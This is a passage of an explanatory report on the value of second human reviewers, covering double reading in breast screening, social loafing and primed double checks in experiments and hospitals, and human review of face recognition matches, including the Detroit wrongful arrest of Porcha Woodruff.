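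Screening is meant to find cancers early, but some of the cancers it finds would never have harmed the woman. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it may lead to surgery she didn't need. A biopsy can therefore confirm a cancer that a second reader found, even when finding it didn't help the patient.

In the European Commission's pooled figures, double reading reduced the number of cancers that turn up between screenings (interval cancers) by 22 percent, from 220 to 172 per 100,000 examinations. It wouldn't have this effect if all of the second reader's extra finds were harmless, so at least some of them seem to have mattered. But the figure comes from three studies of film mammograms, which most programmes have since replaced with digital ones, and the Commission's reviewers found no studies that measured deaths. When the panel voted on the size of the benefit, ten members called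 it small, nine called it moderate and one abstained.

Neither the Dutch nor the English study had a group of women whose mammograms only one person read. Both used the first reader's decisions to estimate the results of single reading, but that reader knew a colleague would look at the same images. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader. If they would be more careful alone, both studies overstate what the second reader adds.

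A bank that counts the AI errors its second reviewer corrects faces a problem similar to overdiagnosis. If the first reviewer catches the wrongly refused mortgages and the second mostly catches small mistakes in repayment dates, the count will make the second reviewer look more useful than they are.

### Pooling separate answers by computer

Screening programmes rarely use more than three readers for one case, so researchers have simulated larger groups on computers to estimate how well they could perform. They collect answers that people gave on their own, draw random groups from them and apply a voting rule, so the members of a group never meet.

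Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76 percent of the women with cancer and 34 percent of those without. A group of five could recall 86 percent of the women with cancer at about the same false alarm rate. With a stricter threshold, the group could instead cut false alarms to 23 percent while finding about as many cancers as one radiologist. The benefit levelled off at around nine members. Groups also did better than their best member, which groups of very unequal skill often fail to do.

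The radiologists in this test set raised far more false alarms than the Dutch first readers, who recalled about 2 percent of women unnecessarily. A group therefore had many more errors to remove than it would in everyday screening.

Under a quorum rule, these groups of five recalled a woman if the share of radiologists who wanted to recall her reached a set threshold. The threshold should lie between the share of radiologists who typically flag a real cancer and the share who flag a healthy woman, so it doesn't have to be half. Wolf and colleagues set the threshold using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half.

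A quorum rule, which overrides the AI when a set number of reviewers object, can catch errors that most of the reviewers miss. Suppose five loan officers work independently, and each catches 30 percent of the AI's hard errors and objects to 2 percent of its correct decisions. A majority vote catches 16 percent of the hard errors, less than one officer catches alone. If two objections are enough, the group catches 47 percent and wrongly overrides 0.4 percent of the correct decisions. But the bank would need five reviews of every file, and it would have to know its officers' error rates to choose the threshold.

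In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) studied 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosing. The 2,069 users submitted a ranked list of diagnoses for each case they tried. A computer merged the lists, giving one point to a first choice, half a point to a second, a third of a point to a third and so on. An individual or group counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among their top three.

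Individuals were correct 62.5 percent of the time. Pairs did 12.5 percentage points better, groups of five did 17.8 points better, and groups of nine were correct 85.6 percent of the time. Pairs of non-specialists were correct more often than individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own field, at 77.7 percent compared with 66.3 percent.

The gain for pairs depends on letting each doctor list several diagnoses. If each doctor could name only one and the pair had to settle on one, a pair that disagreed would have to choose at random, and pairs would on average be no more accurate than one doctor. The same applies to pairs of reviewers who can only accept or override an AI's decision. Larger groups improved accuracy even without the longer lists. When everyone gave a single diagnosis, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points.

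There is also reason for caution because nearly 80 percent of the users were trainees or students. The platform removed or revised cases that several users found unclear, so its case descriptions were clearer than those available for real patients.

*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) used conditions closer to an ordinary consultation. It drew on two data sets, one in which 260 British general practitioners (GPs) diagnosed nine written cases and another in which 30 GPs diagnosed 12 patients played by actors. The GPs chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, so two GPs could base their diagnoses on different facts. The researchers then simulated groups of three to nine and took each group's most common diagnosis.

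Some of the GPs had decision support software that listed possible diagnoses based on the patient's age, sex and complaint. GPs who saw the list before asking questions were right in 69 percent of the written cases, compared with 63 percent for GPs without it. A group of three GPs without the software did about as well as one GP with it, and larger groups did better. With the actors, the software raised a single GP's accuracy from 48 to 57 percent, and even groups of nine without it were slightly less accurate than that. Groups of GPs who all had the early list did best in both data sets.

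The software and the grouping may have worked well together because the list gave each GP more possibilities to consider without telling them the answer. A recommendation to refuse a loan instead gives every reviewer the same answer to start from, so the GP result doesn't show that a group of reviewers would gain as much from seeing the same AI recommendation.

Without the software, pooled diagnoses were less accurate than individual ones for one of the nine written cases and five of the 12 actors. These were mostly the hard cases, for which many GPs gave the same wrong answer. Choosing the most senior member's diagnosis generally reduced accuracy, because GPs with more years in practice were, if anything, slightly less accurate. An organisation that lets its longest-serving reviewer settle disagreements should check that this person is more accurate than the others.

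### What review of AI decisions usually lacks

In the Dutch study of 99,013 examinations and in the three studies that pooled answers by computer, people judged each case without seeing a colleague's answer. English centres often let the second reader see the first reader's decision, and *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that second readers then agreed with recalls more often. The benefit of a second person depends most on independent judgment, which is also the condition that AI review most often lacks. Someone who reviews an AI's decision normally sees the AI's answer from the start, and a second reviewer may see the first one's decision as well.

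Screening readers also get a lot of practice. Those in England have extensive training and must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Experienced loan officers may review as many files, but neither the EU's AI Act nor the American rules set a minimum number of cases for people who review AI decisions.

The medical studies involved factual questions, like whether a woman has cancer. Some AI decisions also have a factual answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person. Others, like the sentencing of young defendants in Virginia, depend partly on values. In those cases, a vote among five judges would show which opinion was most common, but not whether it was correct.

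Screening programmes also learn about both kinds of error. Tests show which recalls were unnecessary, and missed cancers appear later as interval cancers or at the next screening. A bank finds out which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Because of this selective labels problem, it couldn't produce a table like the one from Quinn's data, and it may never learn whether its second reviewer was right to overturn an approval. Hospitals that use AI to read scans can match the conditions of these studies much more closely, if their readers record an opinion before seeing the AI's.

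## Why does a second check sometimes add little?

Second readers in breast screening find extra cancers because they search the images themselves and form their own opinion. A second check may add little if the reviewer doesn't do both. People who share a task may each put less work into it, and a person who knows a colleague's answer may simply follow it.

### Sharing a task can reduce effort

Social loafing means working less hard on a shared task than one would alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others did it with them. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews this research. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their work duplicates someone else's, as a second reviewer's does by design.

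Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested for loafing with a task much like the review of AI decisions. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant. An automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and how it would respond. Participants could let this pass or click to check the report against two measurements. They also had to order chemicals and change coolant. Half of them worked alone, while the other half believed that a partner at the next workstation was watching the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

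Over 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the system's 144 reports, while people working in pairs checked an average of 85 each. Together, the two partners covered an average of 125 different reports, which was not reliably more than one person checked alone. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as many as a person working alone and had chosen reports independently. The pairs' lead came mostly in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as time went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less.

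That experiment measured only effort, because the automated system made no mistakes. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included failures for people to find. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a joint evaluation found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek counted the failures found by either partner, the pairs did no better than one person.

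Cymek told another group of pairs that each member would get feedback on their own performance afterwards. These participants each checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so a pair together found more than one person alone. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had found a similar pattern among 46 people, although expecting feedback reduced the loafing without eliminating it.

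The feedback was due after the experiment, so people monitored better because they expected it, not because they learned from it. A bank that records only that "the team" approved a file recreates the conditions in which people loafed. It could instead record each officer's decision separately and tell the officers that it will review those decisions. These were short laboratory experiments, though, and an officer who is promised feedback for a year but never gets any may stop expecting it.

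### How much lost effort a pair can afford

Loafing doesn't always cancel the benefit of a second person. Let *c* be the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches when working alone. If sharing the task cuts this by a quarter, as in Cymek's experiment, each member of a pair catches 0.75*c*. Suppose that their misses are otherwise independent and that either of them can override the AI. The pair then catches

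1 − (1 − 0.75*c*)² = 1.5*c* − 0.5625*c*²

The pair's combined catch rate is higher than *c* only if *c* is below 0.5 / 0.5625, or about 89 percent. A reviewer who catches 95 percent of errors alone therefore catches more than a pair who each catch 71 percent, because the pair together catches about 92 percent. If sharing cut each person's catch rate by half, an independent pair would never catch more errors than one reviewer working at full effort.

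The loan officers in the earlier example caught 60 percent of the AI's 500 errors, so a pair could put in this much less effort and still catch slightly more errors than one officer working alone. This advantage disappears if both officers tend to miss the same errors. The table uses the correlation formula from the earlier discussion of combining reviewers.

| Errors caught, out of 500 | Misses independent | Misses correlated at 0.5 |
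|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 300 | 300 |
| Two reviewers, full effort | 420 | 360 |
| Two reviewers, each catching a quarter less | 349 | 287 |

In the bottom right cell, the bank pays two officers and catches fewer errors than it did with one. Loafing does even more harm if both officers must agree before the bank overrides the AI. It would then cut the share of errors that a fully independent pair catches from 36 percent to 20 percent.

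The calculation also suggests why Cymek's pairs showed no gain. Either people working alone caught nearly every failure, or partners missed the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a gain. The first explanation is plausible because in earlier experiments of this kind, people working alone checked so thoroughly that pairs could hardly have done better.

Adding more people can make a group less reliable. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, calculated in 2004 what would happen if each added person made the individual members about 15 percent less reliable. According to Cymek and colleagues, crews of two or three would do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

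### When one person checks after another

The people in these experiments watched the system at the same time, but a second loan officer usually gets the file after the first has finished. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested this sequential arrangement in two experiments published in 2022, again with a simulated chemical plant and other tasks in parallel.

In one experiment, the second person couldn't see the first person's quality ratings, and neither of them loafed. In the other, the second person saw ratings from a partner who was nearly always right. The second person checked much less, didn't spend the saved time on the other tasks, and missed more defects than people working alone. Pairs found more defects than one person in both experiments, but seeing the ratings reduced the gain.

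The second person's effort seems to depend on how reliable the first one appears. In a 1997 experiment by Jeffrey Conte and Rick Jacobs, people checked a document for errors after someone else had checked it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, had people look for cracks and other flaws in ultrasound images of a copper part. She told some of the second inspectors that a very experienced colleague had gone first. They searched no worse than second inspectors who had not been told this, probably because they could see that the colleague had found only 66 percent of the flaws.

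A second reviewer may check less carefully when the first reviewer is excellent than when the first is mediocre. This is reasonable up to a point, since an excellent reviewer leaves fewer errors to find, but catching those remaining errors is the only reason to have a second reviewer.

Cymek later dropped the parallel tasks. In two experiments with about 60 people each, participants searched grainy images made to resemble mammograms for a hidden letter E, ignoring letter Fs. A tenth of the 320 images contained an E. Participants had to uncover each image bit by bit with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much they looked at and for how long.

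In the first experiment, partners didn't see each other's marks. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets and pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent expected from two people searching independently at the solo rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6 for one person. Together, partners spent about twice as long on each image as one person did. One person given twice the time might also have found more targets, but the experiment didn't test this.

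In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but actually came from a script. The script marked every target correctly for three quarters of the session and then stopped marking any. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on an image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. They detected unmarked targets at about the same rate as people working alone and raised very few false alarms. Together, a first and a second inspector found 67 percent of the targets in the last quarter, compared with 36 percent for one person.

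That 67 percent may be too favourable. Cymek calculated it by combining the finds of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had seen the script's marks rather than those of the first inspector they were paired with. Still, the second inspectors didn't start rubber-stamping the way they had in the chemical plant. Cymek suggests this was because they had no other work to do. If that is right, a bank should give its second reviewer an hour reserved for checking instead of sending files to someone who is also answering the phone.

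Reviewers can look busy without paying full attention, however. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and two colleagues had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had marked nearly all the defects. The robot missed five defects near the end. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of these on average, and students who followed the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and did not rush. An employer who measured reviewers' effort by minutes per file or pages opened would not have noticed the difference.

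### Following the first reader's decision

A second reviewer can work hard and still lean towards a colleague's answer. Radiologists call one form of this "alliterative error", in which a later reader repeats a mistake from an earlier report.

Cooper and colleagues used data from the CO-OPS trial, covering 1,119,191 women at 43 English breast screening centres, to compare second readers' decisions when they could and couldn't see the first reader's opinion. The software hid that opinion for about a third of the women. When the first reader wanted to recall a first-time attender, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8 percent if it wasn't. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, second readers wanted to recall 2.3 percent of first-time attenders whether or not they could see the opinion.

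Agreement matters in England because centres generally send only disagreements to arbitration. Before statistical adjustment, second readers disputed 38.6 percent of the first reader's recalls when they couldn't see the first reader's opinion and 33.0 percent when they could. If seeing the opinion caused all of that difference, it kept about 2,200 recalls from being disputed. Many of the women in those cases would have been healthy, and arbitrators might have spared them further tests.

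The final results fit this explanation. Centres recalled 3.96 percent of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16 percent otherwise. Of the women recalled, 22.1 percent had cancer with blinding and 20.6 percent without it. Centres found cancer in nearly the same share of women, 0.88 percent with blinding and 0.86 percent without it.

But the trial didn't assign blinding at random. Most centres either always hid the first opinion or never did, and centres that hid it may have had better readers or different patients. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier opinion to see, which suggests that the centres differed in other ways. First readers may have read differently because they knew whether a colleague would see their decision, but part of the gap between centres probably has causes other than blinding.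 The results were similar at the six centres that used both methods, which makes it less likely that differences between centres explain the whole gap.

An earlier Dutch comparison by Elisabeth Klompenhouwer and colleagues had a different result. Pairs of readers caught 83 percent of cancers when the second reader could not see the first opinion and 76 percent when they could, but blinding also raised false alarms from 2.2 to 2.6 percent of women. Since Dutch second readers could only add recalls, they seem to have held back when they saw that a colleague had found nothing. The English readers did not. Perhaps it is easier to contradict a colleague when the disagreement goes to an arbitrator than when it sends a woman straight to hospital. The Dutch groups may also have differed in other ways.

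Readers' relative experience also affects agreement. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 screening cases that 11 readers in the north-east of Scotland had read in pairs. The software initially hid the first reader's opinion, but the second reader could choose to see it. Pairs agreed more when the more experienced reader went first than when that reader went second.

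Some pairs might agree more because they have similar skills, so de Vries and colleagues compared how well the same two people agreed when they swapped reading order. For four of the ten readers they could test, agreement differed depending on who read first. Skill can't explain that difference. Juniors looking at a senior colleague's opinion and deferring to it could, although the records don't show which readers looked.

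Pairs of readers who agreed more often didn't find detectably fewer cancers. This is only weak evidence that high agreement is harmless, because some pairs had read little more than a hundred cases together, and about one cancer would be expected in that many. The study also had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings. The clearest effect was that pairs with high agreement sent fewer cases to arbitration, which reduced workload.

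These readers are specialists with years of practice, and seeing a colleague's opinion changed only about one in twenty of their responses to a recall. A new reviewer of benefit decisions whose manager has already signed the file has more reason to agree with the earlier decision.

### Double checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) covers 5,140 doses given by 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital. Trained observers followed the nurses as they gave the doses. A reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked then compared it with the patient's records to find errors.

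The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy said that the check should be independent. What the observers saw was different:

| Type of check, where the hospital required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

In a primed check, one nurse might hold up the syringe and say, "That's five millilitres, isn't it?" The second nurse then looks for five millilitres instead of working out the dose.

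Required double checks made no detectable difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses. The study provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 doses are far too few to judge them.

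A double check was optional for another 1,577 doses, mostly of medicines that the hospital considered less risky. Nurses double-checked about a quarter of these, and errors were less common in the doses they checked. PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from the researchers' own centre, gives 29 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without. If the check caused the whole difference, nurses prevented one error for every 12 or 13 checks, which took about 80 minutes in total.

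Optional checks may not have caused all of the benefit. Nurses who ask for a check they don't have to do may be more careful in general, which would exaggerate the benefit. Or they may ask mainly when a dose looks odd, and those doses probably go wrong more often, which would hide some of the benefit. Westbrook and colleagues think that nurses' judgement about when to ask is part of what makes optional checks useful. Nurses who choose to ask want to know whether the dose is right, rather than just to get a required signature and continue the round.

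A second check can fail because reviewers skip the faulty step or check it without noticing the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were made before the nurses' double check and could still have been caught, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. The two nurses checked the faulty step without noticing the error in 14 cases and never checked it in the other 15. A checklist might help with skipped steps, but nurses who check a wrong dose and think it is right need a different remedy, such as calculating the dose themselves before looking at the one they are checking.

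### Why the reviews and the experiments seem to disagree

Reviews of the research on double checks are discouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) covered 13 hospital studies, only three of them of good quality. By the reviewers' reading, one of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double checks reduce errors.

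McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, 2023) looked for studies outside healthcare and found nine, on aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine studies.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient safety organisation that has long recommended independent double checks, disputed the hospital review. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019) points out that only seven of the 13 studies compared error rates with and without a double check, and that all seven leaned in favour of it. ISMP also reads both good-quality comparisons as positive. Both described their double checks as independent. One was a randomised simulation in which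 a second nurse improved detection of a wrong vial and, to a lesser extent, of a wrong dose for the patient's weight.

ISMP has a point about the direction of the results. If double checks had no effect, and each study were equally likely to favour them or not, the chance of all seven favouring them would be less than 1%. Westbrook's later result for required checks also leans towards a benefit. But weak studies can share a flaw, and five of the 13 studies relied at least partly on staff to report errors, which leaves many errors uncounted.

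The benefit may also be real but small. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines after a double check and 2.98 after a single one. At those rates, nurses would do more than 1,100 double checks to prevent one error, and the original researchers doubted that the difference mattered in practice. Westbrook's observers counted errors at more than a hundred times those rates, so the two studies clearly counted different things. The number of checks needed to prevent an error depends heavily on what counts as an error.

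Much of the remaining disagreement comes from grouping different kinds of check under one name. Only three of the hospital studies recorded whether the checks were independent or primed, and none compared error rates between the two. A review that pools these studies mostly measures hospitals' usual double checks, which Westbrook's observations suggest are nearly always primed. In an experiment, the researcher can make sure that the second person doesn't see the first answer. The reviews and the experiments can therefore both be right if independent checks work fairly well but ordinary double-checking policies produce few of them.

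The studies outside healthcare are also small. In the 2016 chemical plant experiment, pairs fully checked 11 percent more of the system's reports than people working alone, but with 18 people in each group, the difference could easily have been chance. It took 99,013 examinations in the Netherlands to show that second readers raised the number of cancers found by 13 percent. In an experiment with a few dozen students, a gain of that size would probably not have been statistically significant.

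A second check also adds more when the first one misses more. People working alone in Cymek's letter search found 40 percent of the targets, so a partner had many left to find. An experiment in which single operators catch nearly everything will show little or no benefit from a partner, however careful the partner is. A bank can estimate how much a second check could add by having a second officer recheck a sample of files without seeing the first officer's decisions, then counting what the first officer missed.

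*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, spotting trains on the wrong route in a simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Interruptions made no detectable difference. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match one piece of information against another than when they had to analyse and combine several. The published summary doesn't say how much more accurate the independent pairs were, and the experiment didn't compare either kind of pair with one person working alone.

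This is the best direct evidence that working separately matters, and it agrees with the English and Dutch screening data. It comes from the same Australian group as the ward study and both reviews, while most of the experiments on loafing come from one group in Berlin. Other teams have not yet repeated many of these findings.

Telling people to check independently isn't enough, as the children's hospital found. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten on what affects whether nurses follow double-checking rules and four on ways to get more nurses to follow them. The obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. Some nurses also saw little risk in skipping the check. According to the review, hospitals often count a check as done when the record shows it, although two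 signatures don't show whether the second nurse worked anything out.

ISMP recommends requiring fewer double checks and doing them properly. It advises hospitals to keep them for selected high-risk medicines and tasks, not use them for every high-risk medicine or every child. It also advises hospitals to try barcode scanning and computer alerts that block unsafe orders before turning to double checks. A bank could similarly drop the second signature on routine loans and spend the time saved on the few decisions that could lead to someone losing their home. For those, the second officer would review the file without seeing the first officer's decision and write down their own before the two compare them.

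## Does a two-person rule work when both people see the AI's answer?

Face recognition is the only use for which the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify the result, so it is a good test of what a second person adds. A nurse can calculate a dose before looking at the one a colleague has drawn up, but two people checking a face match can't start from scratch because the AI has already chosen the faces they compare.

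### What a search returns

Police usually start with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software scores every face in a database for similarity to the one in the picture and returns a "candidate list" of the highest-scoring faces, usually in order. A Detroit police employee testified that a search there could return from 10 to 500 faces, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of a woman whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested.

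The reviewer has to decide whether the person is on the list and, if so, which face is theirs. The first decision is easy to neglect. If the police have never photographed the person, the software will still return the closest lookalikes, and in a database of millions some will look very much like the person.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists like these, each with eight faces. They used real Australian passport photos and a commercial face recognition system that searched more than a million passport holders. Half of the lists included an older photo of the person being searched for, taken almost ten years earlier on average for adults, and the other half contained only lookalikes.

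In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45 percent of the adult faces and 39 percent of the children's. The second experiment compared three groups, who had 18 seconds for each list:

| Group | People tested | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who use the software at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

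Someone who answered "not on the list" every time would have caught no fraudulent applications but still scored 50 percent, slightly more than the passport officers. The comparison shows how often the lookalikes fooled people.

The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often, which is useful in police work, where a wrong pick can put an innocent person under suspicion. They missed a face that was on the list about as often as everyone else did. But there were only seven examiners, and the experiment doesn't show whether their training made them better or whether people with a talent for faces had ended up in the job. Years of service made no difference in either group of staff, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

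Real searches are harder than this test in some ways and easier in others. Police stills are usually much worse than passport photos, but examiners can take longer than 18 seconds. The person being searched for was also on half of the test's lists, whereas perhaps one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. People overlook more targets when targets are rare, so White and colleagues suspect that passport officers do worse at work than they did in the test.

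### How a verdict changes the reviewer's standard

People who review face matches often see a verdict as well as the faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same person or two different people. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the response scale, and the effect was the same whether the verdict was attributed to a computer or a human.

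The volunteers were just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones with the labels as without them, but the labels changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two reviewers each correctly reject 80 percent of false matches and correctly accept 80 percent of true ones when they see no AI label. Suppose also that their judgments of similarity follow a bell curve, and that seeing the word "match" on the screen lowers their standard for accepting a match by half a standard deviation. Each reviewer would then reject only 63 percent of false matches but accept 91 percent of true ones.

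The two-person rule lets either reviewer reject a match. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this is the result:

| Who compares the photos | False matches that get through | True matches wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no label | 20% | 20% |
| One reviewer who sees "match" | 37% | 9% |
| Two reviewers, no label | 12% | 28% |
| Two reviewers who see "match" | 25% | 13% |

In this example, two reviewers who have seen the AI's answer let through more false matches than one reviewer who hasn't. The second reviewer still helps, since one reviewer who has seen the answer would let through 37 percent of false matches. But showing reviewers the answer removes much of the strictness that the two-person rule is meant to provide.

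Telling reviewers to ignore the verdict probably won't solve this. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which a made-up algorithm was right about 60 percent of the pairs, wrong about 20 percent and undecided about the rest. People followed its labels even when told to disregard them. As the title indicates, time pressure also makes people rely more on the automation.

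Later experiments have repeated the main result with better algorithms. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people did better with a simulated face recognition system than without it, but consistently worse than the system alone. Even when the system made mistakes only on easy pairs, which more than 89 percent of people could judge correctly unaided, participants often failed to correct them. They also overruled many of the system's correct decisions.

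Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used the real output of a highly accurate system, and only 10 percent of their pairs were mismatches. Some participants saw the system's similarity score and others saw only its yes-or-no decision. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The system got every pair right and no participant did, so a reviewer of pairs like these would have done best by never overruling it. This may not apply to poorer images, such as a blurred still of someone in a hat.

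A confidence score can mislead people too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a culprit's face with three candidates. The researchers had assigned the candidates' confidence scores at random, but participants tended to think that the candidate with the high score looked most like the culprit. Two reviewers who see the same score are therefore likely to favour the same face, even if they work separately.

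### Combining answers instead of passing them on

People and algorithms can do very well together if neither influences the other. In 2018 a team led by Jonathon Phillips, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 57 forensic facial examiners and several other groups. The examiners had three months to rate each pair on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person, and could use their usual tools. Four algorithms compared the same pairs.

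The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-matching one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The median examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68 and the best algorithm 0.96. When the researchers averaged ratings, two examiners did better than one, and one examiner combined with the best algorithm did better than two examiners.

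The examiners in this study never saw the algorithm's ratings. A computer combined the answers afterwards, so an examiner's doubts could offset the algorithm's confidence, and vice versa. In ordinary review, examiners see the algorithm's answer first and it affects their own, so much of the benefit of combining the two may disappear. The study also used only twenty pairs, and none required searching a long list of lookalikes.

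### Who checked the match in Detroit

Detroit has had a stricter rule than the AI Act's since 2019. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), a policy directive, required at least two examiners and a supervisor to corroborate any lead from a search and sign off on it in writing. Under the directive, a lead was not a positive identification.

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the most complete account of the checks made before the arrest. The detective on the case took stills from a petrol station's security video, which showed a woman returning the victim's stolen phone. An investigator, Nathan Howell, ran a facial recognition search that returned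 73 candidates, then narrowed them down to Woodruff.

According to the police report that the court quotes, crime analyst Kamrin Dean then "peer reviewed" the identification and David Collins, the unit's executive manager, "confirmed" it. The opinion doesn't establish whether Howell, Dean and Collins all signed the lead, as the directive required, or what Dean and Collins examined. They may have gone back to all 73 faces, or only compared the still with Howell's choice.

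The court found no evidence of how Howell had chosen Woodruff from the list. The detective's lawyers said that Howell and Dean had FBI training in comparing faces, but the exhibits the lawyers cited showed neither the training nor the method. The picture was poor, and the woman's hat covered her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Nobody knows whether the real suspect was in the database, which, according to the ACLU, contained only arrest photos. If she wasn't, the only correct answer was to reject all 73 candidates.

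The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Presentation to BOPC* (2024), a briefing for the city's police oversight board, describes the normal review process. One analyst compares the faces. If that analyst finds a possible candidate, a second analyst reviews the result, and if the second agrees, a supervisor reviews it. The second analyst's check is primed, because they already know that a colleague has found someone. The check also covers only possible matches, since the briefing mentions no second review when the first analyst finds nobody.

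### How the lineup repeated the error

The day after the search, police showed the victim six photos, including one of Woodruff. He picked her and said he recognised her as the woman he had spent several hours with before the carjacking. He had never seen the computer's list, so his choice looks like strong confirmation.

But the lineup depended on the search. The software had searched a database of millions of faces for those most similar to the suspect, while an officer had picked the other five photos by hand. If the real suspect isn't among the six, a witness who looks for the closest resemblance will tend to pick the lookalike the software found, making the same mistake for the same reason. Using a different photo of the same person doesn't help much. Woodruff's lineup photo was an eight-year-old mugshot, not the picture the search had returned, but it still showed the person the software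 had singled out.

The ACLU says that witnesses also picked the false match in Detroit's two other known wrongful arrests from face recognition, of Robert Williams and Michael Oliver. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, the witness in Williams's case wasn't present at the theft and had only seen the security video. Detroit's police chief, James White, acknowledged in 2023 that going straight from a face recognition search to a lineup can taint the lineup.

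In Woodruff's case, a police captain then approved the detective's request for a warrant, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it. Counting the analyst, the manager and the victim, at least six people endorsed the identification after Howell made it. None of them had much evidence that Woodruff was the suspect beyond the search result and the lineup that followed from it.

The detective recognised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was heavily pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Like the child-welfare workers who looked up the correct records, she had information that the system lacked, but she couldn't act on it alone. She told a superior and the magistrate that Woodruff was the wrong person, and tried to reach the prosecutor's office. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss the warrant. Police released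 Woodruff that evening, and hospital staff treated her for contractions. The charges stayed in place until 7 March, almost three weeks after her arrest.

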